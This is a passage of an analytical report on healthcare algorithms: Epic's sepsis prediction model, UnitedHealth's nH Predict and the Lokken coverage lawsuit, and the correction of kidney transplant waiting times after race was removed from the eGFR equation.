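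*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the 11 results came from a single hospital network and the other two from Michigan, so the average may not reflect the model's performance at other hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. All three sepsis studies did test version 1. Epic cited the four-system study by Wong and colleagues as evidence for version 2.

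### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new model predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international standard requiring both suspected infection and organ damage. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, as all four systems in the study did.

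Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 patient visits and hospital stays. The table shows results with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of cases. The last column gives times relative to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test.

| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true case | Median warning before clinicians acted |
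|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 6.7 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 2.8 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 3.0 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.0 | 3.2 hours |

At Michigan, 87% of the model's flags are wrong and 13% are right, which is between six and seven false alarms for each patient correctly flagged. In 1,000 stays there, the model would correctly flag about 25 patients with sepsis, miss 16 and raise false alarms for about 163 others.

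Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, version 1 would have raised between 6 and 13 false alarms for each true one, roughly twice as many as version 2. Version 2 also depends much less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. It kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted.

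Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in that time. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. These patients became ill so soon after arriving that no model could have given much warning, but hospitals still need another way to find them.

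What counts as sepsis is still unsettled, even after the choice of a better definition, and the model's AUROC varies with the definition used. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition that American hospitals must use for quality reporting, only 2,366 had it and the AUROC was 0.94. A third definition, used for public health surveillance, gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these AUROCs, so a hospital needs to know which definition was used to calculate the figure it is shown.

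Neither study measured whether version 2 saves lives. Earlier warnings can help only if staff respond, which depends partly on how many alerts they get.

### How many alerts staff would see

The figures in the table count each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues assessed every score separately and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, or 24 to 69 to find one who developed it within four hours.

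Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting at three hospitals around Boston, using version 2 of the model without local retraining. Counting each patient once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each true one. Assessing scores throughout the stay gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms per true one. The gap arises partly because the first method uses each patient's highest score and excludes false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before becoming ill.

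Hospitals can mute repeat alerts, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In their simulation, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, though most of the remaining alerts were still wrong. But when Tuttle and colleagues applied the same rule to their data, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because early false alarms silenced alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

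How much this matters depends on what staff do after the first alert. If a nurse dismisses it, muting repeat alerts could hide an important warning. If the nurse puts the patient on a watchlist and checks again every few hours, the repeat alerts add little. At the four health systems, staff using alerts this way would have had to watch four to eight patients for each one who developed sepsis at some point during the stay.

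A threshold that works when a hospital chooses it may also stop working later. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, version 1 of the model raised many more alerts once the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The hospitals were using the same model on a different patient population. Someone therefore has to track how many alerts a hospital gets and have the authority to change the threshold or switch the alerts off.

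### Why organisations kept version 1

Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were on version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still on version 1, nearly three years after version 2 was released. (Dutta and colleagues date the release to November 2022, and Becker's Hospital Review dates it to August 2022.) The critical studies were therefore still relevant to patients at these organisations, despite Epic's objection that the studies are about an old model.

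No evaluator asked the organisations why they had not switched, but the evaluations point to several obstacles. Version 1 used the same fixed formula everywhere, so a hospital could simply turn it on. For version 2, Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000, and its staff first had to match the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records. The group's two smallest hospitals together had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, so either one alone would need nearly three years of records to reach 35,000. A hospital can use version 2 without retraining, as in the test around Boston, but it then loses one of the main improvements.

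The hospital also has to choose a new threshold, because the two versions' scores mean different things. Hospitals in the published studies of version 1 set alerts at scores of 5 to 8. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 on version 2 would have flagged 21% of all visits and stays. A hospital that switched models and kept its old threshold could overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The four hospital systems had also come to depend on the old model's alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently side by side, as Wong and colleagues would have preferred. They instead replaced version 1 directly, kept the rest of the clinical routine unchanged and calculated the old scores in the background. Their experience suggests that the switch is manageable once a hospital has prepared for it.

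Version 1 of the model sent so many alerts that some hospitals turned them off or their doctors ignored them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Turning the alerts off is quick, but a hospital then needs another way to screen for sepsis. If doctors ignore them, the hospital appears to have a working safeguard when it doesn't. In either case, the hospital can't undo the harm to a patient whose treatment started too late.

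### Who checks the model

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Broadly, the exemption covers tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. Urgent alerts fit it poorly, because a clinician who must act quickly has little time to check the reasoning and may just follow the recommendation.

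In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some of these tools, including certain risk scores for cardiovascular events, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the new leniency for software that gives a single recommendation does not cover predictions of time-critical events. The guidance is not entirely clear on this point. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically treated time-critical software as a device, but left it in at least one place. CITI Program, a research training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of software that remains a device.

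STAT reports that a competing sepsis tool from Bayesian Health received FDA clearance in May 2026. Epic defended its own model that year by citing independent validation rather than FDA clearance.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. ONC had required vendors to provide a "model card" for each predictive tool, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label. On 28 October 2026, ONC published a rule ending that requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December.

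ONC wanted to reduce costs for vendors and health care providers by removing the requirement. But the American Hospital Association, whose members were meant to benefit, had asked ONC to keep it, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital has little bargaining power with its health record vendor.

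Hospitals that tested version 1 themselves could have compared their results with a model card, but the card alone would not have exposed the model's weaknesses, because Epic's own figures looked good. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of American hospitals, say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them.

A hospital still using version 1 could leave its alerts on while running version 2 silently, then compare the two on its own patients. The old alerts would influence when staff order tests and antibiotics, so the comparison would be imperfect. The hospital could still estimate how many false alarms to expect and decide which threshold to use before any clinician saw a new alert.

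## nH Predict and appeals against shortened care

Unlike patients whom a sepsis model misses, patients whose insurer refuses to pay for their care receive a decision they can appeal. Those who appeal usually win, but most patients never appeal.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the government. Some members need post-acute care after leaving hospital, such as daily nursing or physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long such a stay will last. In a lawsuit, patients and their families allege that the company let these estimates replace doctors' judgement and ended coverage too early. UnitedHealth denies this, and the court has not yet decided the case.

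### From a predicted stay to a final day of coverage

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that reviews post-acute care for insurers. It started doing this for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020, so the vendor and the deployer now belong to the same group. According to the complaint, as described in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the software compares each patient with a database of 6 million others.

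According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the software estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover and their risk of returning to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. Care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists or other licensed professionals, use the results to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage.

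Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days. The coordinator might schedule a review for day 15 and ask the facility for the patient's records. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot refuse them, so a doubtful case goes to a medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth. The medical director decides whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide. If not, the facility gives the patient a notice that coverage is ending. Payment could then stop around day 17 even though a physician made the decision.

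The timing of reviews can affect the outcome even if every medical director ignores the prediction. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, and the errors are independent, a patient who has four reviews has a 34% chance of wrongly losing coverage.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on it. It also says that coordinators stopped using the software for prior authorisation (the approval of care before it starts) in May 2023. Coordinators still use it to plan reviews during a stay. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

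STAT journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in 2023 that staff had much less freedom than this. According to STAT's summary of their series *Denied by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who strayed from the projections risked dismissal. If 100 patients were each predicted to stay 17 days, the total would be 1,700 days and the 1% allowance would be 17 days. A single patient who needed twice the predicted time would use up the whole allowance unless others left early.

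An earlier article by Ross and Herman, in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan rather than UnitedHealth, stopped paying on day 17. The article reports that the insurer followed the algorithm, which would explain the timing, but the dates could also match if the prediction was accurate and an independent review reached the same conclusion.

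The length of a stay is a poor test of such a prediction for the same reason. If insurers stop paying around the predicted date, many patients will leave around then, and the prediction will look accurate whether or not they had recovered. The length of a past stay, like spending in the care-management score, partly reflects what an insurer was willing to pay for.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

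Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the complaint, he spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physiotherapy. Two and a half weeks later, the insurer decided he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. Lokken appealed and lost. His family paid about $150,000 for him to stay in the facility until he died about a year later.

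UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken had these fractures and received physiotherapy in early July 2022, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It says it lacks the information to confirm much of the rest.

Lokken's estate sued in November 2023, and the plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth has denied since November 2019 because of nH Predict. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven original claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims that remain are breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law treats as part of a contract. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, so the court will examine whether the company kept that promise.

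The case therefore concerns who made the decisions, and the court will not rule on whether patients were medically entitled to more care. UnitedHealth could win even if many of its denials were wrong, as long as physicians really made them. The case would be harder to decide if a physician signed each denial but was under pressure to match the prediction.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that may contain evidence about that pressure. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers documents on how nH Predict works, what benefits the company expected from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It also covers records from the company's internal AI review board, and records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make post-acute care recommendations.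 These could confirm or refute STAT's account of the 1% target.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the source code, rules, data or medical guidelines behind the software. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers wanted staff to use the predictions without being able to test how good the predictions were.

The documents must go back to January 2017, which lets the plaintiffs compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it started using the software. Elkins cited an October 2024 Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

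Progress since then has been slow. UnitedHealth said it needed more time to collect nearly nine years of records, and Elkins moved the deadline from 30 March to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the company got another extension. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) called the central allegation false and noted that neither side had yet questioned any fact witnesses under oath.

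The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes two measures of damages. One is the amount members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review by clinicians, and the other is compensation for the breach of contract itself. UnitedHealth responds to the first by invoking the filed-rate doctrine, which stops people from using such claims to challenge rates that a regulator has approved. The company also points out that many members pay no premium.

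On 1 September, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs another month, until 14 October, to disclose their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). A timetable from May had set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for requesting a class action and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Both may slip, because Elkins also asked the parties to propose extensions to the other deadlines.

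Five of the eight patients in the case have died and will not benefit personally; their estates now represent them. One is William Hull, whose executors took over under the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026).

### How many denials patients appeal

The best recent figures on appeals cover prior authorisation, so they are only an indirect guide to what happens when an insurer cuts short a stay that has already begun.

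KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), by the inspector general's office at HHS (HHS OIG), covers how 19 companies handled requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. The table converts both sets of figures into outcomes per 1,000 denials.

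| Outcome per 1,000 denials | All prior authorisation, 2024 | Nursing facility admission, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Never appealed | 885 | 820 |
| Appealed and overturned | 93 | 171 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 | 9 |

Newer figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can produce the same table for 2025. The fall from 80.7% may also reflect the smaller set of insurers and requests.

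### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The Lokken complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and many news reports have repeated the figure. It is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and the 90% figure would apply only to those two.

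Even with the higher appeal rates in KFF's data, the results of appeals can't establish the error rate for all denials. If every appeal was decided correctly, the 93 successful ones mean that at least 9% of the 1,000 denials were wrong. If 10% of the 885 unappealed denials were also wrong, the overall error rate would be about 18%, and if half were wrong, about 54%.

People with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the true error rate. But some patients may not appeal because they are confused, exhausted or alone, and their cases may be just as strong. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, members get the detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only after they appeal, which makes it harder to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

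A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In such cases the patient still had to wait, but the remedy would be better paperwork rather than better medical judgement.

Success rates also vary widely by type of care and by insurer. Insurers overturned only 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that its members appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51%. A low reversal rate could mean that an insurer makes its initial decisions carefully or that it is unsympathetic to appeals.

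The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facility admission and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. Critics of nH Predict cite this figure, but UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using the software for such requests a year earlier. If that is true, naviHealth's staff made these denials without it.

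Denial rates can mislead too. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of its prior authorisation requests in 2024, more than twice Humana's 5.8%. But UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per member and Humana 2.2, so each company denied about 13 requests per 100 members.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, a safeguard that many other insurance programmes lack. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look carefully at appeals. But in the example, independent reviewers would see only about 22 of the 1,000 cases, and nobody would look again at the 885 that patients never appealed.

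Independent doctors could review a random sample of those 885. This would be much easier than checking an employer's rejected applicants, because the insurer already has medical records for each patient and Medicare's criteria state what qualifies. More modestly, the inspector general recommends that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor that reviewed it. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data by plan and service.

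### What a late appeal can restore

Patients whose coverage ends before they feel ready to leave a nursing facility can go home or pay to stay, which is expensive. Traditional Medicare, the government-run version, paid an average of $16,000 per nursing facility stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

If a patient stays in care, pays for it and then wins an appeal, the insurer can cover the bill. This remedy therefore works best for families who could afford to keep paying after the denial. Patients who went home have no bill to cover, but they have lost weeks of daily therapy. Starting again several months later may not restore the strength they lost or undo the harm from a fall at home.

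An appeal during the stay can help more, but it may only delay the end of coverage. Dale Tetzloff, another patient in the original complaint, was recovering from a stroke when UnitedHealth ended coverage after 20 days. Tetzloff's first appeal, which national statistics could count as a success, extended coverage to 40 days, although a doctor had recommended 100. Further requests failed, and Tetzloff paid about $70,000 over the next 10 months.

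### Medicare's rule on algorithms and its own pilot

Medscape reports that federal rules prohibit Medicare Advantage insurers from relying on software instead of a patient's individual circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The rules also require a clinician to review any denial based on medical necessity, and bar insurers from applying stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does. They took effect in June 2023 for coverage starting in 2024. The denials in the Lokken case date from 2022 to March 2024, so some predate the rules.

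An insurer can comply with these rules and still let a software prediction determine when it reviews a patient, provided that it bases the coverage decision on the patient's condition. A regulator that read only the final denial would see a physician's name and a medical reason, but could not tell whether the prediction had influenced the physician. It would learn more by giving medical directors the same files with and without the predicted discharge date and comparing their decisions.

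CMS is now testing AI-assisted reviews in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorisation. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run for six years. It covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and electrical nerve stimulators. Technology companies carry out the reviews, and CMS says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

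The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that WISeR has produced inappropriately high denial rates. In March 2026 it sued CMS for records about the pilot's safeguards, vendors and performance, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). The lawsuit is about access to records, so it will not decide whether the denials were justified.

A high denial rate alone would not show that the AI was at fault. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of the requests it reviewed in 2024, before the WISeR pilot began, because it required approval only for a few services it already suspected of overuse. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of such denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. To learn whether WISeR does better or worse, CMS would have to compare the same services before and after the pilot began, and have independent clinicians check a sample of the denials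 that nobody appealed.

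## Removing race from the kidney function equation and correcting the waiting list

Patients whose insurer ends coverage too early get nothing back unless they appeal, but American kidney patients have received a correction without appealing. In January 2023, the national transplant network ordered hospitals to search their records for Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of a kidney function equation that included race, and to apply for the missing time on their behalf. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had gained waiting time, typically 1.7 years.

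The formula is a published equation with four inputs that anyone can work out on a calculator. Unlike nH Predict, it was never a vendor's secret, so the case also shows how much openness helps when an institution tries to undo past decisions.

### How a multiplier delayed waiting time

Kidneys filter waste from the blood. Measuring how fast they do so is laborious, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. This estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute, and a lower number means weaker kidneys. The equation for eGFR also uses the patient's age and sex, and until recently it used race. For Black patients, the 2000 version multiplied the estimate by 1.21, and the 2009 version multiplied it by about 1.16.

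An adult on the waiting list can start to gain waiting time once the estimate is 20 or less, or from the start of regular dialysis. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives both 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies, but the equation multiplies the Black patient's estimate by 1.16, giving 20.9, which is too high. The Black patient's unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 17.2 to qualify. If it fell by two points a year, the Black patient would start gaining waiting time about 17 months after a white patient with identical results.

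The delay matters because waiting time largely decides who gets a kidney. According to *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Tennessee, the network's software adds 1/365 of a point for each day of waiting and ranks compatible patients by their points whenever a kidney becomes available. The average wait is three to five years.

### How race got into the equation and who objected

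The first widely used version of the equation, published in 1999, came from a study of diet and blood pressure in kidney patients. Muscle produces creatinine, and the equation's developers justified the multiplier by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. International guidelines later recommended that laboratories report results from the 2009 equation, as *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes.

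Laboratories then added the estimate automatically whenever they tested creatinine. Their reports typically showed two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive (2026). A doctor only had to read the one for the patient's race. Doctors used the same number to diagnose kidney disease, to set doses of drugs that the kidneys remove, and to decide when to refer someone for a transplant. Hospitals entered it into the transplant network's software, which did not separately check how they had calculated it.

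In 2011, Toni Martin questioned the practice in the *American Journal of Kidney Diseases*. In 2016, Harvard medical students asked their professor, Melanie Hoenig, why the formula raised Black patients' scores when they had the highest risk of kidney disease, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. In 2017, Hoenig's hospital, Beth Israel in Boston, became the first to change its calculator, For The Record reports. The two main American kidney organisations, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, set up a task force in July 2020. In September 2021, it recommended that every US laboratory immediately switch to an equation without race.

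### The argument for keeping it

Defenders of the multiplier argued that it made the estimates more accurate. In the data behind the equations, Black participants had higher measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* notes that a score of 75 on the 2009 equation meant about the same measured function in both groups, but a 75 on the new equation does not. If the new equation underestimates a Black patient's kidney function, a doctor may prescribe too low a dose or withhold a drug.

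This is a serious objection, but an adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for many individuals. The equation used race as a proxy for muscle mass and other factors that affect creatinine, and it had no option for people of mixed race. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that the commonly used estimates did not match the patients' measured kidney function well. Without the multiplier, patients reached the threshold of 20 sooner.

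Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, is one way to avoid the dispute. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that a race-free equation using both cystatin C and creatinine comes closer to measured kidney function than one using creatinine alone, with a smaller gap between racial groups.

### The 2021 equation

The replacement uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers refitted the whole equation rather than just deleting the multiplier, so everyone's estimate changed. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives 22.3 if he is Black and 19.2 if he is not. The 2021 equation gives 20.4 in both cases. A Black man's estimate therefore falls to 20 earlier than before, and a white man's slightly later.

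By March 2022, six months after the recommendation, 30% of laboratories said they were using the new equation. By late October it accounted for 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database of 167 million patients. The second figure is higher partly because Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, which together handle over 40% of American tests, both switched that year. Smaller laboratories were slower to switch. In a 2023 survey described in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, 65.8% of laboratories had adopted the equation.

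### From a ban to a search of old records

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the national waiting list, and a non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), has run the list under a federal contract. On 27 July 2022, OPTN banned kidney function estimates that use race. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) explains that hospitals could use any formula without a race variable. The ban did not restore waiting time to people who were already waiting.

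OPTN's board dealt with them in December 2022, when it voted unanimously for a second policy. From 5 January 2023, each hospital had about a year to do the following:

- tell everyone on its kidney list about the policy;
- search for old test results of its Black candidates;
- apply to OPTN for added waiting time for those who qualified;
- confirm in writing that it had finished.

OPTN could refer noncompliant hospitals to its professional standards committee, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

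A candidate qualified if an old result was above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or less without it. Staff called this the "span 20" rule. OPTN's *eGFR webinar effective practices* advised hospitals to calculate the highest old result that could qualify, so they could ignore anything above it. With a multiplier of 1.21, that result is 24.2.

Dexter Welch, the plaintiff in the Tennessee case, is an example of how the calculation worked. He started dialysis in April 2018, and his waiting time initially ran from then. In late 2023, Vanderbilt University Medical Center found a September 2011 kidney function result that was 23 with the race multiplier and 19 without it. Under OPTN's rules, his start date moved back to the day of that test, which added 2,417 days of waiting time, or 6.62 points.

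This was more generous than the ordinary rule, under which a low estimate counts only once the patient is on the list. Welch did not join until 2019, so a white patient with the same history would have received no credit for the years before dialysis. The extra credit is defensible because a doctor who saw a score of 23 had less reason to refer Welch in 2011, although nobody can know when Welch would have joined if the score had been lower.

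*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that 13,528 patients had received corrections by the January 2024 deadline. The median correction added 1.7 years of waiting time, a quarter added more than 2.9 years, and the largest added 21 years. Hospitals can still apply for corrections, and many of the patients who benefit are new to the list. About 30% of the registrations corrected in the first year dated from 2023, after the ban, because those patients' older results had included the multiplier.

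### Did the added time lead to transplants?

The best evidence comes from a study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in March 2026. They compared the trend in transplant rates before and after January 2023. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. That rate then fell, but so did the rate for other candidates, at the same pace, so the decline doesn't suggest that the benefit faded. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the patients whose waiting times were corrected had received a kidney by June 2025, but some of them would have received one without the correction.

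Simple before-and-after figures are less convincing. The table shows Li's results for the period around the 2022 ban, which overlaps with the corrections.

| Group | Chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, before and after | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% → 26.9% | 5.1 → 4.3 |
| White | 20.6% → 21.8% | 6.4 → 5.2 |
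| Hispanic | 23.0% → 23.9% | 5.8 → 4.1 |
| Asian | 18.0% → 21.3% | 5.0 → 4.5 |

Black candidates' chance of a transplant rose by about three percentage points, but so did the chance for Asian candidates, who had nothing to gain from the policy. Deaths fell in every group, and Li does not attribute the fall among Black candidates to the new rules. Signs of an effect are clearer earlier in the process, where the share of Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%.

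A kidney can go to only one person, so moving some people up the waiting list moves others down. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in the transplant rate for everyone else, but a commentary published with the study probably went too far in concluding that the policy had not harmed them. Total transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the ban to 54,621 in the two years after, so white patients received slightly more kidneys than before even as their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. Some of them must still have waited longer than they would have without the corrections, but the delays were spread across too many people to show up in the averages.

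### Who was missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Many of the rest were not entitled to one. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they never had a test result in the relevant range. Others were entitled to a correction but could not prove it.

In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed 274 Black candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois.

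| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results found | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Died before the review | 9 |

Obayemi and colleagues describe all 274 as eligible, but the hospital started from a list of its Black candidates, so some of the 104 may never have had a qualifying result. The others' results were probably held by emergency departments, family doctors or commercial laboratories, whose records a transplant hospital often cannot see. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some clinics erased the old race-based results their patients needed as proof.

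Other individual hospitals made corrections for between 26% and 54% of their candidates. All 230 kidney programmes confirmed that they had done the search, but OPTN had not told them how thorough it had to be. Some contacted patients' previous doctors, while others checked only their own files. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that Jesse Schold found similar variation nationally, and that he suggests patients with better access to care also had more old results to find. If so, patients with the worst access to care benefited least from the correction.

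The policy also did not help people who had died, had become too ill for surgery, or had never been referred by a doctor. Welch received the 2,417 days in December 2023, but Vanderbilt had made Welch inactive on the list 14 months earlier because of poor health. An inactive patient cannot receive a kidney, however many points they have.

### Lawsuits and policy in 2025 and 2026

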